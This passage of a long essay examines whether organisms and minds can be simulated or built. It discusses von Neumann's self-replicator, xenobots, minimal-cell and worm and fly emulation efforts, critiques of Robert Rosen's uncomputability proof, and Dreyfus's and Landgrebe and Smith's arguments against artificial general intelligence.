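Denton's claim that nobody had conceived of a self-copying machine was false when he wrote it, because the mathematician John von Neumann had worked out the principle in the late 1940s. Von Neumann faced an apparent regress. A machine that builds things from instructions needs instructions for itself, which seem to need their own instructions, and so on without end.

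Von Neumann avoided the regress by using the instructions twice. In his design, device A builds whatever a tape describes, and device B copies any tape without interpreting it. Device C runs A, then B, and attaches the copied tape to what A built. If the combined machine is given a tape that describes A, B and C, then A builds a second set of all three, B copies the tape, and C puts them together. The result is a second machine that can do the same again. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading genes to make proteins and copying the whole sequence when they divide. Von Neumann reached the idea several years before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

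He gave the details for an imaginary world, an endless grid of squares in which each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its neighbours. He died before finishing the work, and Arthur Burks completed and published it in 1966. In 1995 Umberto Pesavento published a version, with slightly different rules, that ran on a computer. Denton may have meant that nobody had a workable plan for a physical machine. That would have been closer to the truth, although a 1980 NASA study had sketched a factory on the Moon that would build more factories.

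Von Neumann's machine shows that it is logically possible for something other than an organism to copy itself. But it leaves out most of what holists care about. The squares of the grid never wear out, and the machine never has to eat or repair itself. A bacterium has to make its own membrane and ribosomes out of sugars and salts, and keep replacing them while it copies its DNA.

Xenobots are small moving clumps of cells from the frog *Xenopus laevis*, which Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Michael Levin and Joshua Bongard first described in 2020. A computer generated and tested body shapes made from two kinds of simulated block, one passive and one that contracted. The team then shaped clumps of skin and heart-muscle cells by hand to match the best designs, and some crawled roughly as the program had predicted.

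In 2021 the team described xenobots that could, in a sense, reproduce. These balls of about 3,000 cells swam by beating tiny hairs. In a dish with thousands of loose frog stem cells, the balls swept the loose cells into piles, and the larger piles developed into new swimming balls over about five days. Most lines died out after a generation or two. Using a computer search for better shapes, the team found that C-shaped parents kept the process going for longer.

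The parent xenobots made no new cells, so the experimenters had to supply fresh frog cells for each generation. Those cells' own abilities turned each pile into a swimmer. Xenobots are therefore no evidence that anyone can build a living whole from lifeless parts. They do count against the idea that a designed thing cannot be alive. People and computers chose the shape of these living bodies, which makes them living machines in Kurzweil's broad sense of "machine".

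### Cells

Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute, whose 2010 cell Nicholson discussed, later tried to find out how few genes a cell can live on. In 2016 they announced JCVI-syn3.0, a bacterium with 473 genes, fewer than any other organism known to grow and divide on its own in the laboratory. As in 2010, they put a synthetic genome into an existing cell.

The team first designed a minimal genome mostly from what biologists knew about each gene, and it did not produce a living cell. They then went back to living bacteria and disrupted genes throughout the genome to see which losses the cells could survive. Some genes come in pairs that do the same job, so a cell can lose either one but not both. The team needed three rounds of designing and testing to get a cell that grew, and even then they could not say what 149 of its 473 genes did. This is some of the best evidence for holism from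 modern biology, because the researchers could list all the parts but still had to test whole cells to learn which ones were needed.

Computer models of cells have done better than this might suggest. In 2012 Jonathan Karr, Markus Covert and colleagues at Stanford modelled every known gene function of another small bacterium, *Mycoplasma genitalium*. They divided the cell's activity into 28 processes, such as copying DNA and breaking down sugar. The computer simulated each process separately for one second of the cell's life, updated the shared totals of every molecule, then repeated the cycle. This method can work only if the processes are nearly independent over one second, even though they depend on one another completely over the life of the cell. The model correctly predicted whether the cell could survive without a given gene about 79% of the time.

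Zaida Luthey-Schulten's group at the University of Illinois has since simulated JCVI-syn3A, a version of the minimal cell with 19 genes restored so that it divides more regularly. The group simulated part of its cell cycle in 2022. A newer model, released as a preprint in 2025, covers the whole cycle in three dimensions, which takes the cell about 100 minutes. It follows the cell as it takes in food, makes proteins, copies its chromosome, grows and divides. Chance collisions between molecules make each simulated cell slightly different, as real ones are. The model reproduces the cell's doubling time, its number of ribosomes, and how long its messenger RNA lasts.

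Much of the information in the model came from whole living cells. The group took the starting numbers of proteins from measurements of real cells, and used microscope images to constrain how the simulated cell changes shape as it grows. A holist can fairly say that the group did not derive the cell from its genes, and Denton's claim that nobody could do so still stands. But scientists usually have to measure the starting point of whatever they model, and this doesn't discredit their predictions. Astronomers, for example, predict eclipses after observing where the Moon is. A better complaint is that the model was fitted to growing cells, so the fact that it grows doesn't prove much. Results that were not fitted, such as Karr's predictions about missing genes, are stronger evidence. Those predictions were right often enough to be useful but left plenty unexplained.

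Researchers have weakened the claim that a cell is too interdependent to model in pieces. They have done little to weaken Denton's claim that nobody can specify a living cell and then assemble it, because neither the 2010 cell nor the 2016 cell began as a collection of lifeless parts.

### The worm

Holism begins to bear on minds when we move from cells to nervous systems. The simplest well-studied case is the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons by the usual count. In 1986, after about 15 years of work, researchers published its connectome, a map of which neurons pass signals to which through junctions called synapses. No one has yet built a complete digital worm, which suggests that a wiring diagram may not be enough to reproduce an animal's behaviour.

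*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 experiment on the worm *C. elegans* by Francesco Randi and colleagues. Randi's team used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from what the wiring diagram predicted, mainly because neurons also release chemicals that drift to other cells without passing through a synapse. The worm has more than 300 small signalling proteins of this kind, called neuropeptides, and according to the report no simulation of the worm yet includes them.

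For a holist, this confirms that what a connection does depends on the state of the animal around it. Randi's result proves that the wiring diagram leaves out things that matter, but a complete list might still be possible. Biologists have already matched neuropeptides to the receptors that detect them and found 461 pairings, which they could add to the map as a second, wireless network.

Two worms of the same age and sex can differ in up to 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections, yet they behave much alike. Either many of the connections don't matter much, or something else in the animal makes up for the differences. In the first case, a model of a typical worm wouldn't need to get every synapse right, but copying one particular worm would be much harder.

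The most complete simulation so far is BAAIWorm, from 2024, which joins 136 detailed model neurons to a simulated body with 96 muscles. The body's movements change what the worm senses, which in turn affects the neurons. The simulated worm moves towards food along a realistic zigzag path but does little else. The strength of most synapses was unknown, so a program searched for values that reproduced the activity of real worms' brains. Another group, led by Quilee Simeon, ignored the biology and trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The best of these networks could predict a worm's brain activity for about 20 seconds. If the error keeps falling along the same trend as data is added, predicting two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

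### The fly

In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium, a group of laboratories, published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synaptic connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model in which every neuron follows the same simple rule. It adds up its incoming signals, which gradually fade, and fires if the total passes a threshold. They also estimated from microscope images whether each neuron excites or inhibits the next. Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons also activated the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. So for simple reflexes, a list of parts and connections predicts more than a strict holist should expect.

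In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. The Decoder reported the company's initial claim in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*. The company's later technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It describes how virtual dust on the antennae activates the matching touch neurons in Shiu's brain model. Activity then spreads through the model to one of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and a separate controller makes the legs perform a grooming movement. The program passes information between the brain model and the simulated body every 15 milliseconds.

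Controllers produce much of the behaviour of Eon Systems' virtual fly. For walking, the company adapted controllers that other researchers had trained to imitate real flies. The virtual fly uses only a handful of command neurons, while a real fly has over 1,000, and the company chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. It conceded that the fly's vision is "somewhat 'decorative'" because it barely influences what the fly does. The model has no hunger, hormones or learning. The company also wrote that the results do not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour.

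Some neuroscientists were angry about the original claim and accused the company of gross misrepresentation, according to the essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. Others responded with an experiment. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of a *C. elegans* worm to the body of a simulated fly. They trained an artificial neural network, by reward and repeated trial, to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one. A worm has no legs, and its nervous system contains nothing about how to use six, so the skill must have come from the training.

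In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga suggested that any random network might produce a walking fly if it were connected to the body the way Eon did it. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, partly agreed and told The Transmitter that the virtual fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly". Benjamin Cowley, another neuroscientist, proposed scrambling the connectome as a control, to see whether the behaviour survives. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a controller laid out like the fly's connectome to move a simulated fly in several ways. The same test matters for their work, because good walking alone doesn't show how much the fly's own wiring contributes.

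More such demonstrations appeared in September 2026, after the release of a connectome of a male fly's whole central nervous system. Videos showed virtual flies playing the video games *Doom* and *Beat Saber*. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find had no full loop from sensing to movement. The maker of the *Beat Saber* fly said that it had learned a single track and could not play others.

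These all resemble Vaucanson's duck, except that their makers mostly say what is faked. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it produces the right behaviour through the same internal causes as the original. They give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary, which would fall short. It might write exactly in the person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make one up. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes research on brain emulation, applied a similar standard to Eon's fly and concluded that it was not a functional upload. To check an emulation, researchers would have to compare the activity inside the model with activity inside a real fly, as well as watching how it walks.

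### How far away is a brain?

By that standard, nobody has emulated the brain of any animal. Researchers have not yet recorded 90% of an animal's neurons at once while telling each cell apart. The best recordings of *C. elegans* cover about half. The largest piece of mouse brain mapped in full detail is a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole. A similar piece of human cortex contains about 16,000 neurons, of which researchers had completely checked 104 by the time of the 2025 report. Maps are improving faster than recordings. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. But a map is made from a dead brain, so researchers still have to record activity from living animals.

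Kurzweil can still reply that the work is unfinished, and none of this gives holists proof that it can't be finished. Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. It might need only neurons and synapses, or also neuropeptides, hormones and the supporting cells around the neurons. They regard this as a question for experiment, and the worm is the most likely place to answer it. In 2023 Gal Haspel and colleagues proposed systematically stimulating every neuron in *C. elegans*, measuring how each one responds to its inputs, and building a simulation from the results.

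Suppose they did this and the simulated worm behaved like a real one, even in situations it had not been fitted to. A holist could reply that the measurements came from neurons in whole, living worms, not from separated parts. That would be true, as it was of the minimal cell. But the finished simulation would need nothing more from a living worm. The holist would then have shown that people must study the whole to learn what the parts do, which is a much weaker claim than that nobody can reproduce what the whole does.

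## Did Robert Rosen prove that organisms cannot be simulated?

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen (1934–1998) used mathematics to argue that no computer program can capture everything about an organism. In *Life Itself* (1991) he claimed that the working parts of an organism make one another in a closed loop, and that no machine can contain such a loop. If he was right, faster computers and better maps of the worm will never be enough to complete a digital one. Several mathematicians and computer scientists have since examined the proof and concluded that it fails, though many of them still think Rosen described something important about life.

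### Metabolism, repair and replication

Rosen followed his teacher Nicolas Rashevsky's motto of throwing away the physics and keeping the organisation. He ignored what a cell's parts are made of and described only what they do to one another. From 1958 he worked on what he called (M,R)-systems, where M stands for metabolism and R for repair.

An enzyme helps a chemical reaction along and comes out unchanged. The enzyme glucokinase, for example, turns glucose and the energy-carrying molecule ATP into two other molecules. Rosen treated an enzyme as a map, which in mathematics is a rule that gives one output for each input. He then combined all of a cell's enzymes into one large map, f. If A is the set of possible raw materials and B is the set of possible products, f takes some a in A to some b in B:

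f : A → B, with f(a) = b

Enzymes wear out, so the cell has to replace them, and it builds the replacements from its own products. Rosen called this repair. It is a map Φ that takes a product and gives back a metabolism, so its output is itself a map. If H(A,B) is the set of permitted maps from A to B, then:

Φ : B → H(A,B), with Φ(b) = f

But the repair machinery wears out too. A second repair system could rebuild it, but the second would need a third, and so on without end. Rosen therefore wanted a further map, β, that rebuilds Φ from f. He called this map replication, and he had to find it among the things the cell already makes.

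His solution was to let a product act as a map. A fixed number can act as a map if we apply different rules to it. Applied to 3, "double it" gives 6 and "square it" gives 9, so the number 3 takes each rule to a result. Mathematicians call this evaluation at 3. In the same way, evaluation at b takes each repair map Φ to the metabolism that Φ builds from b. If no two permitted repair maps build the same metabolism from b, we can reverse this map, so that it takes a metabolism f back to the only Φ that could have built it from b. The reversed map serves as β, and b is enough to specify it.

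The loop is now closed, because metabolism makes b, b (acting as β) makes Φ from f, and Φ makes f from b. Rosen described this in Aristotle's terms, in which a thing's material cause is what it is made from and its efficient cause is what makes it. A cell gets its materials from outside, but it makes all of its own efficient causes. Rosen called this closure to efficient causation and proposed it as the definition of an organism. This definition is a more exact version of Kant's condition that the parts of a living thing produce one another.

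### A two-element example

The argument depends on whether evaluation at b can be reversed, and a small system shows why this is hard. If A and B each contain only 0 and 1, there are four maps from A to B: *copy* leaves the input unchanged, *swap* exchanges 0 and 1, *all zeros* always gives 0, and *all ones* always gives 1. A repair map assigns one of these maps to 0 and one to 1, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 repair maps.

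Suppose the metabolism is *copy* and the product is 1. Four different repair maps would rebuild *copy* from 1:

| Repair map | What it builds from 0 | What it builds from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Φ₁ | *copy* | *copy* |
| Φ₂ | *swap* | *copy* |
| Φ₃ | *all zeros* | *copy* |
| Φ₄ | *all ones* | *copy* |

*Copy* and the product 1 don't determine which of the four repair maps the system contains. This holds for every metabolism and product, because evaluation at b always sends four repair maps to each f. So the loop can't close if every map is permitted.

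Closure is possible if the system permits fewer maps. Suppose the only possible metabolisms are *copy* and *all zeros*, and there are only two possible repair maps. One always builds *all zeros*. The other builds *all zeros* from 0 and *copy* from 1. Only one repair map builds *copy* from 1, so the product 1 and the metabolism *copy* determine the repair map. Closure still fails at the product 0, because both repair maps build *all zeros* from 0.

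This example is a smaller version of one by Letelier, Soto-Andrade and colleagues (2006) in *Organizational invariance and metabolic closure*. They used the numbers 0 to 11 and permitted only metabolisms that multiply by a fixed number and keep the remainder after division by 12. That leaves 12 of the nearly nine trillion possible maps. If the raw material is 5 and the metabolism multiplies by 7, the product is 11, and exactly one permitted repair map rebuilds the metabolism. If the metabolism multiplies by 2 instead, two permitted repair maps rebuild it. If the raw material is 4 and the metabolism multiplies by 5, no permitted repair map rebuilds it.

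Rosen had published on these systems for decades without giving a worked example. Christopher Landauer and Kirstie Bellman claimed in 2002 that what he wanted was mathematically impossible, but the arithmetic shows that they were wrong. It also shows an omission by Rosen, who often wrote as if all maps were permitted.

Determining a part is also different from making it. If only one key fits a lock, the lock determines the key's shape, but somebody still has to cut the key. Letelier and colleagues interpret the condition as one about information. A mechanic knows which part a car needs, but a cell has no mechanic, so its own network of reactions must determine which part is needed.

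Their second example suggests that this condition is too strict for a cell. In it, molecules s and t join to make st, s and u make su, and st and u make stu. Each reaction needs a catalyst, and only the three products can serve as catalysts, so there are 27 possible assignments. Letelier and colleagues excluded those in which a molecule helps to make itself, and one that gave a product no use. Three assignments remained, and in each of them the network makes all its own catalysts. Yet the network fails Rosen's test, because the reactions don't determine which of the three assignments it uses. Rosen's mathematical condition is therefore stricter than the biological idea he wanted it to express.

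In *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity*, Siekmann (2017) argues that Rosen didn't need evaluation maps. A modeller can pick any β that turns f into Φ and label it with any element of B. But then the modeller has built closure into the system rather than derived it. On this view, Rosen's claim that organisms are closed to efficient causation is a hypothesis for biologists to test, not something he deduced.

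### From closure to computers

Rosen's claim about computers relies on the Turing machine, an idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. Its head moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols according to a fixed table of rules. Given enough tape and time, a Turing machine can compute anything an ordinary computer can. Rosen called a map simulable if some Turing machine, given any input, stops after a finite number of steps with the right output. He called a system a mechanism if *all* of its models are simulable.

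An organism that is not a mechanism could therefore have many good computable models, as long as it also had a noncomputable one. Rosen's theorem would have implied that computable models of organisms always leave something out, not that they are impossible, so the simulated bacteria of recent years do not refute him.

His proof starts by supposing, for contradiction, that a mechanism contains a closed loop of efficient causes. Rosen held that in a machine the hardware drives the software from one state to the next, but the software cannot make hardware. So if a piece of hardware has a maker inside the machine, that maker must be more hardware. Adding the maker enlarges the machine, but the new piece then needs a maker of its own, and so on without end. The designer could instead give the existing pieces extra jobs, but Rosen argued that this means dividing up their states endlessly. He believed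 he had already shown that a mechanism has a largest model of finite size and a finite number of smallest ones, so neither process could go on forever. He concluded that no mechanism contains such a loop, and that organisms, which do, are not mechanisms.

For this to work, all of the following have to be true:

- Organisms are closed to efficient causation, in the same sense of the phrase that the proof uses.
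- Every mechanism has one largest model, which contains everything anyone could know about it.
- Splitting a mechanism into its smallest models and putting them back together are exact opposites.
- Software never produces hardware.
- A process counts as computable only if it eventually stops.

### Faults in the proof

*In defense of mechanism* (Wells, 2006) argues that Rosen made a simple mistake in his argument for a largest model. Rosen reasoned that without a largest model there would be an endless series of increasingly detailed models, each with its own finite program, which he said was impossible. But the whole numbers form an endless series too, and each is a finite string drawn from the same ten digits. A programmer can also make any program longer by adding instructions that do nothing.

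Even if a largest model exists, it may not contain what Rosen needed. Chu and Ho (2007), in *Computational Realizations of Living Systems*, consider a grid of squares like von Neumann's. Such a grid can act as a Turing machine if it has the right starting pattern, but a second grid with the same rules and a random starting pattern almost certainly won't. By Rosen's definition of a model, both grids have the same largest model, because it only distinguishes the possible states of the squares. Nobody could tell from that model which grid contains a working reading head. So even if a system's largest model contains no closed loop, the system itself might. A defender of Rosen could add the starting pattern to the model, but would then have to rebuild the rest of the proof on a new definition.

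Chu and Ho also prove that taking apart and putting together are not exact opposites in any finite system with more than three states. Suppose the state of a system is the top card of a deck. Suit and rank together identify the card, so these two measurements are a complete analysis. To assemble a model from separate parts in Rosen's sense, we would have to divide the deck into two piles, with one measurement distinguishing only cards in the first pile and the other only cards in the second. Suit and rank don't divide a deck that way. Mechanisms are finite systems, so the result applies to them.

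Wells also objects that machines are full of closed causal loops. They are, but many are not the kind Rosen meant. A thermostat switches on a heater, and the heater's warmth switches off the thermostat, but neither makes the other. Von Neumann's self-copying machine is a better counterexample, because it makes another machine, and the whole process can run on an ordinary computer. Rosen replied that von Neumann had confused hardware with software, which Wells denies. A program can represent a loop in which things make one another even though, as Rosen could still point out, the computer running it makes none of its own chips.

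Chu and Ho say that Rosen's theorem might be correct but remains unproven, and they doubt that his proof is worth repairing. They do not claim to have shown that organisms can be simulated.

### Writing the loop as a program

A more direct way to challenge Rosen is to write down a computable system with the loop he described. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, did this in the λ-calculus, a notation for functions that Alonzo Church introduced in the early 1930s. It can compute exactly what Turing machines can. It suits Rosen's purpose because the same expression can be a function in one place and an input or output in another. If fA means "f applied to A", the loop becomes three equations:

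fA = B

ΦB = f

Bf = Φ

Substituting the first and third into the second leaves one equation for f:

f = ((fA)f)(fA)

Here f appears on both sides, so any solution is a fixed point, something that a rule leaves unchanged. For example, the rule "halve it and add one" leaves 2 unchanged. The λ-calculus contains a standard expression, Y, that gives a fixed point for any rule. Mossio and colleagues use it to obtain f, and B and Φ follow from f. They suggest thinking of the result as three programs, each of which writes the next, and note that programmers use this kind of circularity all the time.

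Their solution is less impressive than it sounds. Y works for any rule, so we learn little about living things from its success here. This particular f also never produces any output, because computing it requires computing f first. But it's easy to find a solution that does run. If f, B and Φ are all the same program, one that ignores its input and returns itself, then all three equations hold. Nobody would call this program alive, which suggests that the equations leave out most of what matters about life, but they contain nothing that a computer can't handle. The two-element system is computable too. Its maps are all different and its loop closes at the product 1, yet it can be worked out by hand.

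Mossio and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to Rosen's requirement that a computation must stop. They consider this definition too narrow, though they allow that his demonstration might be correct under it. The standard theory of computation includes programs that run forever. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the given program will stop, but this does not rule out programs that never do. Like a living cell, the program that controls a traffic light does not stop and deliver an answer, yet every step the program takes is computable.

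They do agree with Rosen that a running program is never itself a closed loop of makers, whatever it represents. The only efficient cause in a Turing machine is the reading head, and no Turing machine that people have built produces its own. In the terms used for the sea-urchin embryo, a computer can simulate closure without instantiating it. This is a good reason to deny that a simulated cell is alive, but not to think that the simulation must get the cell's behaviour wrong.

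### Louie's defence

Rosen's former student A. H. Louie has defended the theorem against attempted refutations in a series of papers. In *Topology and Life Redux*, Louie and Kercel (2007) base their defence on impredicativity. A definition is impredicative if it picks something out by referring to a collection that includes it, as "the tallest person in the room" does. Louie and Kercel argue that a closed loop of efficient causes has this structure, because each map in the loop is among the possible outputs of another. They infer that each map is ambiguous between maker and product, and conclude that no program can capture the loop because computation does not allow ambiguity.

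Mossio and colleagues answer that Rosen's loop is circular but not impredicative, because its three maps are defined in terms of one another and none is defined by means of a collection that includes it. They add that impredicative systems can still be computable, and give the example of System F, a logical system with impredicative definitions that has guided the design of programming languages. Anthony Chemero and Michael Turvey had also argued that impredicativity makes the loop uncomputable, but in 2008 they accepted that impredicativity and uncomputability have no necessary connection.

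The supposed ambiguity is not a serious obstacle either. When the λ-calculus applies an expression x to itself, the x on the left is the function and the x on the right is the input, so the position of each x makes its role clear. Louie and Kercel also cite von Neumann's difficulty in describing a triangle exactly, but computers can handle some ideas that are hard to define. Programs now learn to recognise shapes from examples, without an exhaustive description.

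Louie and Kercel also observe that one could define a complex system as one that contains a closed loop of efficient causes. Anyone who adopts this definition would still have to prove that every system with such a loop has a model no computer can run. Louie and Kercel refer back to *Life Itself* for that proof, but its argument is the one in dispute.

### Adding time

Rosen's diagrams leave out time. Metabolism, repair and replication all depend on one another at once, which makes the loop look paradoxical. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, argues that Rosen's reasoning depends on assuming that we can model a living system without reference to time or to what the system is made of. Korbak adds time to the model and finds that the argument against computability is then no longer valid.

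Ribosomes make proteins, including the ones they are built from. If we ignore time, ribosomes and these proteins each seem to need the other first. In a real cell, existing ribosomes make the proteins for new ones, so a program can calculate each generation of ribosomes from the one before. The sequence doesn't go back forever, because at some point it reaches the origin of life.

Rosen deliberately left time out because he wanted to describe the organisation that stays the same throughout an organism's life while its materials are replaced. That is a reasonable thing to study, but a description without time can't show that a process in time is impossible to compute. Korbak's criticism is aimed especially at enactivists, who think cognition arises from a living body's activity and sometimes rely on Rosen. They believe time and material matter to life, so they can't consistently accept an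 argument that ignores both.

López-Díaz, Sayama and Gershenson (2024), in *The Origin and Evolution of Information Handling*, extend Korbak's method. They give each process its own time scale and calculate the probability of each state of the system from earlier states. They also represent the system as a group of simple communicating machines that count each catalyst's uses and retire it after a fixed number. They accept Rosen's view that one machine working step by step cannot capture the loop, and conclude that life goes beyond ordinary computation. Their model gives little support for this, because an ordinary computer can imitate a finite group of machines with rules this simple by updating them in turn. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) reports a more modest suggestion, that many processes running side by side may describe Rosen's systems more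 naturally than one function applied to another. This would improve the description of the loop without showing that computers cannot simulate it.

### Closure and minds

The idea of closure has fared better than the theorem. Mossio and colleagues think most people in the field would accept closure as a necessary condition for life, though perhaps not a sufficient one. Biologists have also revised Rosen's account. He assumed that each gene makes one enzyme, which is now known to be too simple. In 2021 the biochemist Jannie Hofmeyr published a version that separates the cell's building machinery from the instructions it follows, so the same machinery can build different things. This version keeps the closed loop and does not need Rosen's condition that evaluation be reversible.

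Some writers still treat the theorem as proven. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) relies on it to argue that no purely computational process can have the organisation of a living thing, and Mark Bishop and Slawomir Nasuto draw on Rosen in an argument about consciousness discussed later. Anyone who argues this way needs a new proof, or a different reason to think that computers cannot replicate life. Mossio and colleagues suggest that the turbulent chemistry of the cell, where tiny differences can have large effects, might provide such a reason, but they admit that nobody has a full formal argument for it.

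Even if Rosen had been right, his theorem would rule out only a complete simulation of an organism. Engineers could still build an organism, and Rosen's holism is unusual in allowing this. He wrote that he would call anything that realised an (M,R)-system a living thing, "whatever its material basis may be". Like Kurzweil, he thought that organisation matters and material does not, but he denied that a computer program could have the right organisation. An artificial cell made of unfamiliar chemicals, or a factory that made and replaced all of its own machinery, could in principle qualify as alive on his view.

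The theorem would also need a further premise to bear on minds. According to Wells, psychologists including Michael Turvey and Robert Shaw have endorsed Rosen's critique of mechanism, which would count against computer models of thinking. But Rosen's three maps describe how a system makes and replaces its parts, not how it perceives, reasons or feels. A program can correctly check a proof even though somebody else built the computer it runs on.

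Louie and Kercel try to supply the missing premise. They say the nervous system is to the mind as the organism is to life, and Kercel had earlier argued that the brain contains a closed loop of its own. He described three kinds of communication in the brain: signals across synapses, chemicals that spread between cells, and signals among the supporting cells called glia. In his view, each is contained in the interaction of the other two. The three certainly affect one another, but so do a thermostat and a heater, and Rosen's definition requires parts that make one another. Even if Kercel found such a loop in the brain, he would still have to show that thinking or feeling depends on it, and that it doesn't just keep brain tissue alive.

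## Are living minds too complex or too open-ended for an algorithm to match?

Rosen's argument was about organisms, and his followers needed extra premises to apply it to minds. Other critics of AI argue directly about intelligent behaviour. They say that people can cope with situations nobody could have described in advance, but that computers cannot, because they only carry out instructions.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made an early argument of this kind in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, and then in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). AI programs at the time worked mainly from facts and rules that programmers had written down. Dreyfus argued that skilled people mostly don't work this way. For example, a driver who sees a ball roll into the road brakes because a child may be running after it. A rule for this would need further rules for when to ignore it, such as when a lorry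 is close behind, and those rules would have their own exceptions. Dreyfus thought that this regress ends in a background of bodily skill and shared practice that nobody has ever put into words. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, summarizes Dreyfus as concluding that computers may know *that* something is so but will never know *how* to do things.

Dreyfus was largely right about written rules. Neural networks got much further because they learn from examples, so nobody has to state the background for them. Dreyfus considered such networks in the introduction to the 1992 edition of his book, and argued that one would generalise as people do only if it shared our needs and emotions and had a body like ours. Language models have no such body, yet they usually take a question as the asker meant it, which is a good part of what Dreyfus thought they would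 lack.

### Systems too complex to model

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue more generally that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence, is impossible for mathematical reasons. Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith said that overcoming these mathematical barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of the calculus. The book's second edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the same core argument.

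Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings. Computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, and in their view mathematicians can model such systems only in part and for limited purposes. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that nobody can write a program with the abilities of such a system, and they stress that faster computers would make no difference. They call themselves strict materialists, so their argument does not depend on a non-physical mind.

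A *complex* system, in their sense, is more than a complicated one. A gearbox may be complicated, but engineers can predict what it will do from physics and the layout of its parts. Simon goes through the seven properties that Landgrebe and Smith think defeat prediction of that kind:

- The system evolves. Parts come and go, and new kinds of part appear.
- How its parts interact depends on what kind of part each one is. An enzyme and the molecule that fuels it play different roles, whereas a planet's mass and motion are all that matter to its orbit.
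- Several physical forces matter at once.
- It is non-ergodic, which means roughly that averages are a poor guide to what it will do.
- It is driven. Energy from outside keeps it from settling into equilibrium.
- It depends on its context, and the boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting.
- It is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start can become large ones later.

Landgrebe and Smith think living things have all seven properties. But the list doesn't distinguish intelligent things from others, because a hurricane has most of these properties too. Simon adds that being complex and chaotic doesn't help a hurricane last long.

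Of the seven, Landgrebe and Smith now rely most on non-ergodicity. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they explain it with a gamble described by Ole Peters. In each round, a coin toss multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. Suppose she starts with $100. After two rounds there are four equally likely results: $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, so a large group of players gets richer by 5% a round. But three players in four have lost money, and nearly everyone who keeps playing ends up with almost nothing. In an ergodic process, the average across many players matches the average for one player over a long time. Here the two averages differ, so a player can't use the group's average to predict her own long-term results.

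They connect this with machine learning. To train a program f, engineers give it n examples and adjust it to reduce its average error:

R̂(f) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here f(x₁) is the program's answer to the first example, y₁ is the correct answer, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. Engineers hope that this average is close to the error the program will make on new examples. Statistical theory justifies this hope only if the new examples come from the same source as the old ones, with the same probabilities. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so this condition always fails. They conclude that good test results don't guarantee good performance on future examples.

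The gamble exposes a gap in this step. The gamble is non-ergodic, but its odds never change, so someone who watched a thousand rounds could learn the odds and keep using them correctly. Landgrebe and Smith warn that real complex systems are less regular than the gamble. But in that case, real systems are hard to learn because their rules or circumstances change, which does not follow from their being non-ergodic.

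A trained program may also work in new conditions even if nothing guarantees that it will. People who learned to drive in Leeds have no guarantee that they can drive in Lyon, where traffic keeps to the other side of the road, but they usually can because most of what they learned still applies. Only testing can show how far a program's skills carry over.

### Getting the result without copying the cause

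Defenders of AI sometimes answer Landgrebe and Smith with the universal approximation theorem, which states that a neural network with a single middle layer of units can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. So if intelligent behaviour is such a function, some network can approximate it. Landgrebe and Smith correctly reply that the theorem doesn't show that training will find that network, and that it applies only to a function that stays fixed.

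Another answer comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who proposed in 1985 that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. Landgrebe and Smith call this a conjecture and add that using it would require knowing the state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and of everything around them. This is a fair reply, but they concede an important point by claiming only that nobody can obtain a complex system's equations and starting state, not that its behaviour would be uncomputable if these were known. This is a weaker claim than Rosen's, so their conclusion follows only if obtaining a model of the human system is the only way to get a computer to behave intelligently.

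It is hard to see why an algorithm would have to model the brain to match what it does. AlphaFold 2 predicts protein shapes without modelling how proteins fold, and a language model similarly produces text without modelling how the brain does. Its developers train a neural network to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, then train it further by rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. The result is a mathematical model of how text continues, built without any equations for nerve cells.

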